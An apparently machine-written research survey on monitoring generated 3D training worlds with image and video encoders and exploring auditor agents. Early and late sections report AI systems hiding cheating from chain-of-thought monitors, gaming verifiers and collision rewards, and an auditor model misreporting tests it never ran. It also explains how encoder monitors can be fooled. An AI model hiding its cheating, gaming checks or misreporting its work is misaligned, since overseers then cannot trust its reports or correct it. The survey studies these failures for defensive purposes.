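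OpenAI describes a training run in which a model found two ways to cheat that affected nearly all its training environments. The monitor could detect both, and staff patched the bugs that allowed them. This was a good use of a monitor because the patches removed the opportunity to cheat without rewarding reasoning that merely looked cleaner. But Korbak and colleagues warn that such patching might put "evolutionary pressure" on chains of thought across training runs. Staff would keep fixing the loopholes that models discuss openly and miss those that models exploit without mentioning them.

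A falling alarm rate is not enough to show whether a repair worked. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) presents a mathematical model of a coding agent that loses its reward when a monitor detects cheating but keeps it when cheating goes undetected. The agent increasingly hides its cheating on tasks it cannot solve honestly, so the monitor detects less, just as it would if the cheating had stopped. If the agent gets more reward for correctly reporting that a task is impossible, it gradually switches to doing that. A similar approach might work for a world generator. A developer could reward it for declining requests for worlds it cannot build soundly, which would give it an alternative to producing a world with visible or hidden faults.

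Developers who refuse to act on a monitor's alarms lose part of its value. *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, counts iterating or even training against a detector among the benefits of having one, since this lets developers study ways to remove the problem. A developer could limit the damage to the monitor by tracing flagged houses to a cause, such as a routine that omits collision shapes, and confirming the repair with a test that does not use the monitor. GRAFT, a method from Hu and colleagues, instead confines what a model learns from detected cheating to a separate set of parameters, which the developers delete after training. In small models with simple monitors, this could prevent cheating, including some that the monitors had missed.

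Developers who want to keep monitoring separate from training also break that separation by accident. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that OpenAI graded chains of thought in some reinforcement learning runs for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, despite its policy against doing so. The company found no clear loss of monitorability, though it could not rule out harder-to-measure effects. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses a similar error at Anthropic, which exposed the reasoning to the reward in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The error also affected two earlier models.

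Redwood Research thinks that inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward function would probably have revealed the 8% error. The chance of missing it would have been about 0.02%. But another error at Anthropic affected fewer than one episode in 10,000, so a sample of 100 would have had at most a 1% chance of catching it. Redwood also proposes changing only the reasoning in random episodes and checking whether the reward changes. A world developer could similarly scramble the monitor's scores and check whether rewards change or different worlds reach training.

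In *Efficient Multimodal Agents for Auditing 3D Worlds*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built an automatic auditor that explores worlds and reports faults, and they suggest that such auditors could supply rewards for training agents that build worlds. Their auditor succeeded in 55.9% of tests with a planted fault. If builders were trained on its verdicts, that rate might no longer hold for the worlds they build, because training would not penalize the faults it missed. Faults in objects that change over time would be likely to persist, since no model tested in *WorldAuditBench* found more than 12.5% of them.

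Keeping a monitor entirely out of training does not protect it from drift that has other causes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that chains of thought will become harder to monitor as models advance, partly because of reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data. Anwar and Bakker (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, add that training models to reason more briefly can weaken the link between what they write and what they do. A house generator rewarded only for learnability might likewise begin to produce different kinds of faults. The monitor that used to catch 70% of faulty houses could then catch far fewer, even if nobody had ever acted on its score.

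## The view that stronger encoders can close the gaps

Supporters of stronger encoders trace each blind spot to how a particular encoder was trained. CLIP, for instance, represents orientation poorly because captions rarely mention which way a chair faces. Its training also did nothing to counter adversarial perturbations, which are small computed changes to an image that move its embedding a long way or to a chosen place, so it has little resistance to them. An encoder trained differently need not have the same gaps, and a generator could then neither exploit them nor drift into them.

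Researchers have reduced several of CLIP's known weaknesses by retraining or editing it, usually at some cost.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training combines two searches that work against each other. For each training image, an inner search finds the small change that does the most damage. The outer search then adjusts the network's weights so that it performs well despite that change:

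$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the network's weights and $\delta$ the change to the image. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is larger when the network does worse. The limit $\epsilon$ caps the change to each pixel value. Most experiments on CLIP use $\epsilon=1/255$, which is one step on the usual 0-to-255 brightness scale.

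The inner search usually uses projected gradient descent. It moves every pixel value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, cuts back any change larger than $\epsilon$, and repeats.

TeCoA (2023) was the first method to fine-tune CLIP in this way. It replaces the label with a caption such as "A photo of a dog" and trains the image encoder to keep matching altered pictures to the right caption. FARE (2024) needs no labels. It searches for the change that moves an image's embedding furthest, then trains the encoder to bring that embedding back to where the original CLIP encoder $f_0$ put the unaltered image:

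$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\big\lVert f_\theta(x+\delta)-f_0(x)\big\rVert^2\Big]$$

FARE suits a monitor well because the new embeddings stay close to the old ones, so the operator may not have to rebuild the reference set.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* that the inner search can be too narrow. They altered pictures of six kinds of animal to make them match a standard caption less well. This always worked, but only 64.8% of the altered pictures also became a worse match for richer descriptions written by a language model. An encoder trained on such pictures learns to resist a weak attack, so their method, SAFT, alters each training picture against five descriptions at once.

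The table gives average accuracy on 15 image datasets that were not used in the fine-tuning. The altered images contain the worst change that a 100-step search found within 1/255.

| Image encoder | Unaltered images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ordinary fine-tuning | 52.7% | 6.6% |
| TeCoA (2023) | 43.1% | 26.0% |
| FARE (2024) | 58.7% | 17.9% |
| SAFT (2026) | 55.3% | 35.4% |

On Tiny-ImageNet, the set of small photographs on which all these encoders were fine-tuned, SAFT raised accuracy on altered images from 14% to 53% but lowered it on unaltered ones from 79% to 73%. SAFT beats ordinary fine-tuning in both columns, but ordinary fine-tuning on such a narrow set probably damaged CLIP's performance elsewhere, so the Tiny-ImageNet figures give a fairer idea of the tradeoff.

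Even SAFT loses more than a third of its correct answers when pixel values change by a single step. A stronger set of attacks cut its average accuracy on altered images from 35.4% to 30.1%. Its accuracy under attack also varied greatly between datasets, from 79% on one set of everyday objects to 4.5% on a set of aircraft models, where it got only 13% right even without an attack. Figures for photographs may therefore not apply to rendered houses, so a developer who monitors rendered houses would have to measure robustness on them directly.

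### Fréchet distance with a robust encoder

The same training can protect a comparison of whole collections. In *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs*, Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2022) attacked the Fréchet distance, trying both to raise and to lower it, using the image encoder InceptionV3 and photographs from ImageNet.

First they made worthless images score well. For each photograph $x_r$, they started from random noise and adjusted it for 100 steps to bring its embedding close to the photograph's:

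$$x_g=\arg\min_x\lVert f(x)-f(x_r)\rVert_2$$

The results still looked like noise to a person, but as a set their Fréchet distance from ImageNet was only 1.05. For comparison, realistic faces from the generator StyleGANv2 had a distance of 2.65 from real faces.

Then they made good images score badly by altering each ImageNet photograph to push its embedding as far as possible from the original, changing no pixel value by more than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. People cannot see these changes, but the distance between the altered and original collections rose from 0 to 7,929. On CIFAR-10, a set of much smaller pictures, the noise images reached a distance of 9.94, and changes of 0.01 to good images raised the distance to 473.

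Alfarra and colleagues then repeated both attacks on InceptionV3 encoders that they had trained adversarially, one with a tighter limit on $\delta$ and one with a looser limit. The looser limit gives a more robust encoder. For ImageNet, the distances were:

| Largest change to a pixel value | Ordinary encoder | Robust encoder, tighter limit | Robust encoder, looser limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7,929 | 21.0 | 4.5 |
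| 0.02 | not reported | 293.8 | 92.1 |
| 0.03 | not reported | 657.9 | 264.6 |
| 0.08 | not reported | not reported | 960.7 |

Noise images optimized against a robust encoder got no closer to ImageNet than 340.

Distances are easier to interpret within one encoder, because each encoder has its own scale. The fall from 7,929 to 4.5 therefore does not mean that the robust encoder is 1,800 times better. With the more robust encoder, ImageNet photographs with heavy random noise were at a distance of 198 from the originals, so the optimized noise images, at 340, would stand out clearly. But photographs with changes of 0.03, or about eight brightness steps, were at 265, farther than those with heavy noise. The robust encoder resisted the attack that made noise pass as photographs, but slightly larger changes could still make good images look bad.

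The noise-image result matters more for a monitor, because an attack that makes bad worlds look good lets them through, while one that makes good worlds look bad causes false alarms. The search for noise images was a reasonably demanding test, since it used the robust encoder's own gradients and had no limit on how far it could change the pixels. But it used a single method with 100 steps, and a longer or different search might have come closer than 340.

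### Switching off the ability to read

CLIP has another well-known weakness, the typographic attack, in which text in an image changes the image's embedding. A photograph of a cat with the word "Goose" on it can have an embedding close to that of a goose.

Making an encoder larger does not by itself stop text in an image from misleading it. *Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested five openly available CLIP models on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with a wrong label written on each photograph. From the smallest model to the largest, accuracy was 47%, 52%, 54%, 47% and 62%. Without the written labels, accuracy rose from 74% for the smallest model to 85% for the largest.

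Hufe and colleagues then looked for the parts of CLIP that process written text. CLIP's image encoder divides a picture into patches, and units called attention heads pass information between them. The final embedding comes from an extra slot, the class token, which collects information from the patches. For each head, they measured what share of the class token's attention to the patches fell on written text. They went through the heads from the highest share to the lowest and blocked each one's contribution to the class token if this improved accuracy on the attacked photographs. They stopped when blocking the next head would have lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by a full percentage point.

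In the smallest model, blocking 8 of 144 heads was enough. Across the five models, accuracy rose by 17 to 22 points on the attacked photographs and fell by less than one point on the ordinary ones. On other datasets the loss reached 1.7 points.

Later methods find the heads without labelled images. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) breaks each head's output into simpler features and checks which images activate each one. A feature that responds to one kind of object activates on similar images, while one that responds to text activates on images that may have only writing in common. Suppressing the heads with mostly text features raised average accuracy on a set of only 180 photographs with misleading notes from 45.6% to 82.4%, compared with 63.7% for *Dyslexify*. On a set of 1,000, the new method reached 69.9%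 and *Dyslexify* 66.1%.

The new method lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 1.0 point. A version that suppresses a head only when its output is unusually strong reduced the drop to 0.2 points, but accuracy on the smaller set fell to 76.8%.

These gains depend on how a system uses the encoder. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, found the heads in under a minute by testing them with random vectors, and got similar gains for CLIP itself. But the method raised accuracy under attack by only 0.01 to 1.73 points when they applied it to the image encoders inside seven large vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. Those models use information from all the patches, while a monitor that uses CLIP's single embedding is closer to the setting where the method worked well.

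Hufe and colleagues also compared *Dyslexify* with a much simpler defense, which did better. They ran a text detector on each attacked photograph and blurred whatever it found. For the second-largest model, this gave 80% accuracy, compared with 69% for *Dyslexify*. Blurring works with any encoder, but the operator has to run the detector on every frame.

Both defenses make the encoder worse at recognizing words, which a monitor of generated worlds may need to do. *Dyslexify* lowered the smallest model's word-recognition accuracy from 56% to 25%, and the other models lost between 8 and 30 percentage points. Suppose a generator makes an office where an exit sign hangs over a cupboard. An agent trained there could learn to ignore signs, and a monitor that cannot read the sign would not detect the problem.

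Hufe and colleagues did not test attacks designed to get around their defense. They considered this infeasible because no gradient leads from the embedding back to the choice of a word. But an attacker can try different words, fonts and positions and keep whatever works.

### Making CLIP keep more detail

Other researchers have tried to make CLIP represent more of what an image contains. Training an image generator to recreate pictures from their CLIP embeddings can show what the embeddings leave out. If a dog faces left in the original and right in the copy, the embedding probably did not record its direction well.

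Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *un2CLIP*, used such a generator to improve the encoder. They kept the generator $G$ fixed and trained the encoder $E$ to make the original image more probable given its embedding:

$$\max_E\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[\log p_G(x\mid E(x))\big]$$

Because the generator already takes CLIP embeddings as input, freezing it helps keep the encoder's output close to the original embedding space. When the researchers trained the generator as well, it recreated images slightly better, but the encoder improved less.

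The test used 135 pairs of images that CLIP tends to confuse. The images in each pair differ in one of nine ways, such as color, number of objects or viewpoint, and a pair counts as correct only if the encoder matches both images to the right captions. For one widely used CLIP model, the score rose from 19.3% to 32.6%, or from 26 pairs to 44. This is real progress on pairs chosen for their difficulty, but guessing at random for each image separately would get about a quarter of the pairs right.

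The progress was also uneven. On the 15 pairs that differ in orientation or direction, the same model went from two correct to none. With so few pairs, this may be chance, but it gives developers a reason to test each kind of difference separately instead of relying on an average.

Keeping more detail can also make a monitor noisier. The encoder is trained to record anything that helps recreate the picture, including the pattern on a curtain. If this spreads ordinary kitchens further apart in the embedding space, a faulty one may be harder to pick out, even if its embedding now records the fault.

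### Detecting altered frames

An operator could also leave CLIP unchanged and use its sensitivity to detect tampering. Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026) noticed in *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* that attacks on other image classifiers also shift CLIP embeddings in a recognizable direction. Their detector compares each image with ten captions, such as "An image with noise" and "An image with corrupted pixels". It then combines the ten similarities into one score, using 200 clean images to set each caption's weight.

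The researchers measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a random altered image scores higher than a random clean one, so guessing would score 50%. The detector averaged 85% to 93% over seven attacks, depending on which classifier the attacks had targeted. It scored lower, 63% to 86%, on CW and DeepFool, two attacks whose changes tend to follow the edges of objects instead of looking like noise.

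Krakover and colleagues tested only attacks that targeted other classifiers. An attacker who knew about the detector could also try to keep the ten similarities normal. The wording of the captions matters too, since the caption "A noisy image" was almost useless.

This detector also conflicts with adversarial training, because it relies on tiny changes moving CLIP's embeddings, which adversarial training is meant to prevent. An operator who wanted both would probably need two encoders. Even then, the detector would find signs of altered pixels, not faults such as a missing collision shape.

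### Sensitivity and invariance

Adversarial training makes an encoder less likely to react to irrelevant changes, but it can also make it more likely to ignore changes that matter.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, constructed images whose content looked completely different to a person but which produced the same outputs from an ordinary classifier. They attributed this partly to the usual training loss, which doesn't reward a network for using more evidence once it has enough to pick the right label.

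Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, then showed that defenses can make this worse. They altered handwritten digits so that human judges saw a different digit, but kept the changes within the range that robust classifiers had learned to ignore, or provably did ignore. The robust classifiers kept giving the old answer, and they made this mistake more often than undefended ones.

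The reason is simple. Suppose training succeeds, so that no change of size $\epsilon$ or less moves an embedding by more than a small amount $\eta$:

$$\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon\;\Rightarrow\;\lVert f(x+\delta)-f(x)\rVert\le\eta$$

Then any two frames within $\epsilon$ of each other have nearly the same embedding, whatever the difference between them means for an agent.

Whether this creates a blind spot in practice depends on how training measures the size of a change. Alfarra and colleagues limited the Euclidean length of the whole change when they trained their robust encoders. In a 224×224 image, changing every color value by 0.01 of its range gives a length of $0.01\times\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or about 3.9. Changing a patch of 4×4 pixels by half the range gives $0.5\times\sqrt{48}$, or about 3.5. An encoder that ignored every change of length up to 3.9 would therefore ignore the patch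 too. A patch that size could be all that shows whether a door across a room is bolted.

Supporters of stronger encoders can reply that this problem comes from how the change is measured, not from robustness itself. The CLIP methods instead limit the change to each pixel value. With a limit of 1/255, the bolt changes some pixels by far more than the encoder is trained to ignore, and few differences that matter to a robot would stay within that limit at every pixel. The conflict becomes serious only as the limit grows.

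A better measure would make the encoder sensitive to differences in bolts but not in wallpaper, whatever their size in pixels. However, Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a measure that agrees perfectly with the true labels is as hard as solving the classification task. To build such a measure for a monitor, a developer would already have to know which differences between worlds matter. An imperfect measure can still help. A developer could train the encoder to separate pairs of houses that differ only in whether the doors are bolted, and to keep together pairs that differ only in wallpaper.

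### Changes larger than the tests

Adversarial training trains an encoder to withstand pixel changes only up to a small limit, but a generator can make much larger ones. New wallpaper can shift pixel values by 50 brightness steps, fifty times the limit in the CLIP experiments. An encoder that withstands every one-step change may still fail when a generator redesigns the room.

Defenses against written words, which are large, visible changes, work fairly well, but they target one known weakness. The noise images in Alfarra and colleagues' experiment had no size limit, and the robust encoder still placed them far from the photographs. This is the best evidence that robustness can extend beyond the changes used in training, but telling noise from photographs is much easier than telling a faulty house from a sound one.

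If developers know which visible faults to expect, they can train an encoder to represent them, and the fine-tuning results suggest that this would help. The effect on a generator under continued optimization pressure is harder to predict. Closing one blind spot removes one way to pass the monitor, and the faults that still pass may be rarer or harder to produce. But optimization may instead lead to another fault that is easy to produce, since the altered pictures that worked against one caption suggest that attacks fit whatever they are optimized against. To find out which happens, researchers would have to improve an encoder, tune a generator against it again, and count the faulty worlds that pass.

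Better training also cannot make up for what is missing from the rollouts. A video encoder could learn that robots do not pass through walls, but that would help it detect a faulty house only if a robot walked through one of the house's walls during a recorded run.

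## The view that worlds must be tested by acting in them

A robot learns by pushing a door, lifting a cup or walking into a wall and seeing how the house responds. Supporters of interactive testing argue that footage cannot establish what those responses will be, so a person or a machine has to test the house by acting in it.

The argument applies even to a perfect encoder, because a recording shows the world's responses only to the actions the robot took. If the robot always uses the doors, the house with a missing collision shape can look exactly like the intact one.

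In practice, how a world looks is some evidence of how it responds to actions, because a generator that makes kitchens look right may also make them work right. The dispute is over how strong that link is in real generators, and whether an automatic auditor can do better by acting in the world than by judging its appearance.

### Motion in video embeddings

Some faults barely affect an embedding even when they are plain in the recording. The Fréchet distance for videos usually relies on I3D, an encoder trained to recognize human actions. Ge, Mahapatra and colleagues (2024), in *On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance*, made two damaged copies of the same videos. In one, they warped every frame of a video the same way, which left the picture distorted but steady. In the other, they warped each frame differently and slightly less strongly, which made the picture flicker badly. Most people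 would find the steady copy closer to the originals, but the flickering copy scored slightly better, with a distance of 310.52 from the originals compared with 317.10 for the steady one.

The weaker warping may explain part of that result. When the researchers matched the quality of individual frames, flicker raised the distance by 3.6% to 35.7%, depending on the dataset. I3D is therefore sensitive to flicker, but often only weakly.

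They also tested how well videos with no motion could score. They took 16,384 generated clips, replaced each with its first frame repeated 16 times, and selected 2,048 of these still clips to lower the distance, which fell by 32% to 55%. For one generator trained on time-lapse videos of the sky, the selected still clips scored 115.55, better than the 157.13 of its unselected moving clips. This is more worrying for a monitor than the flicker result, because selecting on an embedding score rewarded videos in which nothing happens. A filter on worlds might similarly favor learned simulators in which objects never respond, though nobody has tested this.

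Switching to VideoMAE-v2, an encoder trained to fill in hidden parts of videos, largely removes the problem. With its embeddings, selection reduced the distance of still clips by only 5% to 13%, and the selected sky clips remained far worse than the moving ones, with a distance of 362.84 against 174.79. Ge and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the training objective. An encoder can recognize someone playing the saxophone by detecting the saxophone, so training it to name actions does little to make it represent motion.

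Lee and Kim traced the difference to particular directions in the embedding space. Their method finds the map $T$ that moves the reference distribution onto the generated one at the lowest total cost, treating both as normal distributions. The contribution of a direction $w$ of length 1 is the average squared movement along it:

$$\text{FD}(w)=\mathbb{E}\big[(w^\top(x-T(x)))^2\big]$$

Over a full set of perpendicular directions, these contributions add up to the Fréchet distance. Lee and Kim rebuilt the steady and flickering videos and found the direction in which steady distortion moves the embeddings most, and the one in which adding flicker moves them most. They then measured how much of the flickering videos' distance from the originals lay along each. With motion blur as the distortion, the shares were:

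| Encoder | Main appearance direction | Main flicker direction |
|---|---|---|
| I3D | 33% | 2% |
| VideoMAE-v2 | 6% | 47% |

The two directions can overlap, so their shares can't be added together. The contrast was also milder for clips from ModelScope, a real video generator. Over the top ten directions of each kind, appearance accounted for 29% of the distance and flicker for 15% with I3D, while each accounted for about 10% with VideoMAE-v2.

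These results support using stronger encoders as much as they support testing worlds by acting in them, because flicker appears in the recording and a better encoder detects it.

### Good video from unreliable simulators

Encoders that represent motion can still miss whether a simulator responds correctly to actions. *WorldArena* (Shang, Li et al., 2026) studied 14 models that generate video of robot arms at work. One of its measures uses V-JEPA, an encoder trained to predict missing parts of videos, to compare generated clips with clips from RoboTwin, a conventional physics simulator. The models Cosmos-Predict 2.5 and CtrlWorld scored almost the same on this measure, at 0.93 and 0.92.

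The researchers then ran five robot policies in each of these two models and compared their success rates with those in RoboTwin. The success rates in CtrlWorld matched RoboTwin's closely, and those in Cosmos-Predict 2.5 matched less well. The policies succeeded more often in both models than in RoboTwin, which Shang and colleagues take as a sign that the models partly overfit to successful runs. A robot trained in such a model could learn that a bad grip works. The test covered only five policies, but these embeddings would have given a monitor no basis for ranking the more faithful model higher.

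The same study averaged 16 measures of video quality into one score. That score correlated at 0.825 with human ratings of the videos, but at only 0.360 with how well a model could plan a robot's actions. The second figure is very uncertain because the researchers tested only six models as planners. *World-in-World* (2025) similarly found that controllability mattered more than visual quality for success at tasks.

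### Auditors that explore a world

*WorldAuditBench*, published in September 2026, contains 213 tasks across 13 environments, each task with one planted anomaly. A vision-language model acting as auditor sees the world in first person, takes up to 40 actions, and submits a report with pictures as evidence. For comparison, the researchers had a small model wander through each world for 60 seconds and gave the recording to the same vision-language models to inspect.

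GPT-6 Astra, the best auditor that chose its own actions, found 42.3% of the anomalies. When the five models only reviewed recordings, they found between 6.6% and 17.4%. The table shows success by family for people and GPT-6 Astra.

| Family | Example | People | Acting | Reviewing recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static physics | A chair floats above the floor | 89.8% | 59.3% | 20.3% |
| Interactive physics | A player can walk through a fence | 81.3% | 29.3% | 17.1% |
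| Spatial consistency | An object changes as the viewer moves | 76.3% | 45.1% | 25.5% |
| Temporal consistency | A sign vanishes while nobody is looking | 78.1% | 12.5% | 0.0% |
| Semantic consistency | An object does not fit the historical setting | 88.6% | 68.2% | 13.6% |
| All | | 83.4% | 42.3% | 16.4% |

Changes over time were the hardest to find, and no model found more than 5 of the 40. To catch one, an auditor has to see an object, look away, return and notice the difference.

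Much of the gap between acting and reviewing arose because the recordings often didn't show the anomaly. Human raters judged that GPT-6 Astra's own exploration exposed the anomaly in 68.1% of tasks, compared with 34.7% for the wandering model that made the recordings. GPT-6 Astra identified 62.1% of the exposed anomalies when acting and 47.3% from recordings. If the recordings had exposed the anomaly in 68.1% of tasks and GPT-6 Astra had still identified 47.3% of those, it would have found the anomaly in about 32% of tasks, which would have closed about 16 points of the 26-point gap.

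The results for interactive physics, which Yang and colleagues list separately for each game engine, fit this explanation. In the Unreal Engine worlds, where anomalies were farther from the start, four of the five models found none of the 22 interactive faults from recordings. In the Three.js worlds, Gemini 3.8 Flash found 10 of 19 from recordings but only 5 of 19 when it chose its own actions. The wandering model may have bumped into more things there. Finding a wall without a collision shape mainly requires some agent to walk into it, and a different agent can report the fault.

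### Small explorers and a large reviewer

Yang and colleagues divided their auditor's work in this way. Only a small model, with 4 billion parameters, acts in the world. Six copies of it explore, each with its own 40 actions. A much larger model, Gemini 4 Argon, reviews each recording for possible faults, then compares the possible faults from all six and drops those that the pictures do not support.

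The small model learned from runs by Gemini 4 Argon in worlds with planted faults. The researchers had instructed Argon to follow a rule from search theory, which is to check next the candidate $i$ with the largest

$$\frac{p_i\,q_i}{c_i}$$

where $p_i$ is the chance that the candidate is faulty, $q_i$ the chance that the check would reveal the fault, and $c_i$ the cost of getting there. Suppose a wall 10 meters away has a 6% chance of being faulty and a check would reveal the fault 90% of the time. Its score is 0.0054. A lamp 2 meters away with a 1% chance and an 80% check scores 0.004, so the auditor should try the wall first.

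The researchers kept only runs whose reports matched the game engine's records. In the Three.js worlds, 31% of all runs passed, but only 11% of runs about missing collision shapes did. According to the engine's logs, Argon sometimes reported tests it had not carried out, such as walking through an object it had only walked past. An auditor's account of its own actions therefore needs to be checked too.

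On *WorldAuditBench*, the combined auditor found 55.9% of the anomalies at $0.69 per world. Gemini 4 Argon exploring alone found a statistically indistinguishable 54.9% at $3.22 per world.

Yang and colleagues split success into three steps. The auditor has to reach the anomaly ($E$), trigger it by doing whatever makes it show ($T$), and recognize it ($R$):

$$P(S)=P(E)\,P(T\mid E)\,P(R\mid T)$$

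The explorers reached 91.1% of the anomalies and triggered 88.3%, so they triggered 96.9% of those they reached. The reviewer recognized 58.0% of the triggered ones. The product is

$$0.911\times0.969\times0.580\approx0.512$$

This figure is below the measured 55.9% because the researchers could only estimate from positions and movements whether an explorer had triggered an anomaly. The auditor succeeded on 119 of 213 tasks, but only about 109 of those successes met their rule for counting an anomaly as triggered. The rule probably missed some real triggers, since it requires an explorer to come within a few meters of most collision faults, or to look away for several seconds from an object that changes.

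Recognition is the weakest step. Triggering every anomaly would raise success only slightly if recognition stayed at 58%, while perfect recognition would raise it to at least 88%. The explorers reached 87.5% of the anomalies that involved changes over time, but the auditor found only 22.5%.

Adding explorers has limits as well. One explorer triggers 65.7% of the anomalies on average. If every explorer had that chance on every anomaly, independently of the others, six would trigger

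$$1-(1-0.657)^6\approx99.8\%$$

They actually triggered 88.3%, so some anomalies are hard for all six. More copies of the same explorer will help little with those anomalies, which a generator under optimization pressure would be most likely to keep.

This auditor weakens the strongest version of the argument that worlds must be tested by acting in them. An agent still has to walk into a wall to test whether it is solid, but the model that judges the result can work from a recording. An operator could therefore send the explorers' recordings to an embedding-based monitor instead of a large reviewer. Nobody has reported how well that works. Even Gemini 4 Argon missed 42% of the triggered anomalies, and an embedding averaged over the frames would lose the order of events that reveals a walk through a wall.

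### Cost and missed faults

Cost is one objection to interactive audits. At $0.69 each, audits of a million worlds would cost about $690,000, and each audit takes around six minutes. An operator might therefore use embeddings to check every world and explorers to audit a sample.

Some interactive tests do not need an intelligent agent. Yang and colleagues confirmed the planted collision faults in their Unreal Engine training worlds by sweeping a capsule the size of the player through the affected objects. A developer could run a similar script on every wall in a program-written house, and changing the wallpaper would not affect the result. The script needs a list of what is supposed to be solid, because a robot should be able to walk through a doorway. A learned simulator also has no stored shapes for the script to inspect.

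Published success rates probably overstate how often auditors would succeed in ordinary use. *WorldAuditBench* gives each auditor a worked example and a hint about the type of anomaly. For Gemini 3.8 Flash on the 126 Unreal Engine tasks, removing the example lowered success from 33.3% to 31.0%, and removing the hint as well lowered it to 15.9%. An operator checking a new house would not know which type of anomaly to hint at, so the auditor would have to search for every type.

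Each of the benchmark's ordinary tasks also contains exactly one anomaly. When the researchers planted two in each scene and told the auditor how many there were, it found both in only 3 of 42 runs. A developer who fixed the reported fault and assumed there were no others would usually be wrong.

Suppose one house in ten is faulty and an auditor catches 55.9% of the faulty ones with no false alarms. Then 4.7% of the houses that pass would still be faulty. If the auditor caught only half as many without a hint, the figure would be 7.4%. One audit therefore reduces the number of faulty houses but gives weak assurance about any particular one.

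False alarms could make this worse. The benchmark cannot measure how often auditors report faults in sound worlds, because every world in it has a fault. Maniar and Banatt (2026), in *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting*, included clean worlds in their test at the game company Riot Games. They prepared 48 groups of quests in a role-playing game, each with one version containing a planted bug and one without it. The agents got no hint about the type of bug. The two best models each found 31 of the 48 bugs (64.6%). Depending on the model, between 0% and 10.7% of reports were false, and the agents also found up to 11 bugs that nobody had planted.

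This is encouraging, but the agents worked mainly from the game's internal state, such as nearby objects and quest progress, which a robot's camera would not give them. They used screenshots only as a supplement. An auditor of program-written worlds could have similar access to that state, but an auditor of a learned simulator would usually have only the frames.

### Auditors used as rewards

Yang and colleagues propose using an auditor's verdicts to reward world builders, and a similar method already exists for web pages. In *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an automatic assessor opens each generated page in a browser, chooses and performs a series of user actions, and scores how the page responds.

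Builders can game an auditor like any other reward. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of methods for checking robot behavior, warns that a checker is less useful for training a policy than its accuracy on ordinary examples suggests, because training pushes the policy toward examples the checker scores wrongly. The 55.9% comes from faults that researchers placed by hand, with no builder trying to get past the auditor.

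Testing physics directly does not stop a generator from exploiting the test. *PhyScene3D* (2026) used reinforcement learning to make a generator of tabletop scenes produce fewer colliding objects. Collisions became rarer, partly because the generator produced sparse, simple layouts that ignored its instructions, and the average quality score from a GPT model fell from 8.96 to 8.47. Using corrected layouts as examples during training reduced collisions further, to 3.86% of objects, while preserving more detail. A house generator rewarded for passing collision tests might likewise learn to leave out furniture.

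The model that judges the evidence can be fooled too. *Gaia2* (2026) describes experiments in which an agent trained against an automatic verifier learned to write output that confused the verifier's language model into accepting it. Adding another check to the verifier stopped this. The researchers could fix the problem because they had noticed the exploit, and exploits are harder to notice when the only sign of trouble is a rising score.

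Auditors that miss many faults may be especially easy to exploit. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained 4-billion-parameter models to explain the decisions of software policies, using verifiers that the researchers had weakened in known ways. An exact verifier recorded the true score without influencing training. In every replication, training with one overly lenient verifier led to lower true reward than training on the exact score, and another reduced it more. An auditor that overlooks 44% of planted faults is lenient in the same sense, though explaining policies is a very different task from building houses.

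A generator could also beat an exploring auditor by making faults harder to reach. In *WorldAuditBench*, Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded on 33.3% of the Unreal Engine tasks. Its success rate rose to 38.1% when it started at a third of the usual distance from the anomaly, and fell to 23.0% when it had half as many actions. A generator rewarded for passing such an audit could therefore gain by making its houses larger without fixing any faults. Allowing more actions in larger houses would help the auditor somewhat, but raising the limit from 40 to 60 increased success only to 34.9%.

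## What can differ while the CLIP embedding stays the same

The four views differ first on what an encoder's blind spots contain. If CLIP's blind spots contained only wallpaper, a generator could drift into them without harming the agents trained in its houses. If they also contain the number of plates on a table or whether a drawer is open, a CLIP-based monitor could pass houses that teach a robot the wrong thing.

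The useful test cases for a CLIP embedding are differences that anyone looking at the frames could see. A missing collision shape is not a useful case, because ordinary footage does not show it.

### Image pairs that CLIP confuses

*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) describes a search for such differences among photographs from two large collections, ImageNet and LAION-Aesthetics. The researchers compared the photographs using CLIP ViT-L/14 and DINOv2, an encoder that learned from images without captions and tends to preserve more visual detail. They kept pairs of images $a$ and $b$ for which

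$$\cos\big(f_{\text{CLIP}}(a),f_{\text{CLIP}}(b)\big)>0.95\quad\text{and}\quad\cos\big(f_{\text{DINO}}(a),f_{\text{DINO}}(b)\big)<0.6$$

If two pictures look different but have nearly the same CLIP embedding, the embeddings probably omit whatever distinguishes them. Such pictures are called CLIP-blind pairs.

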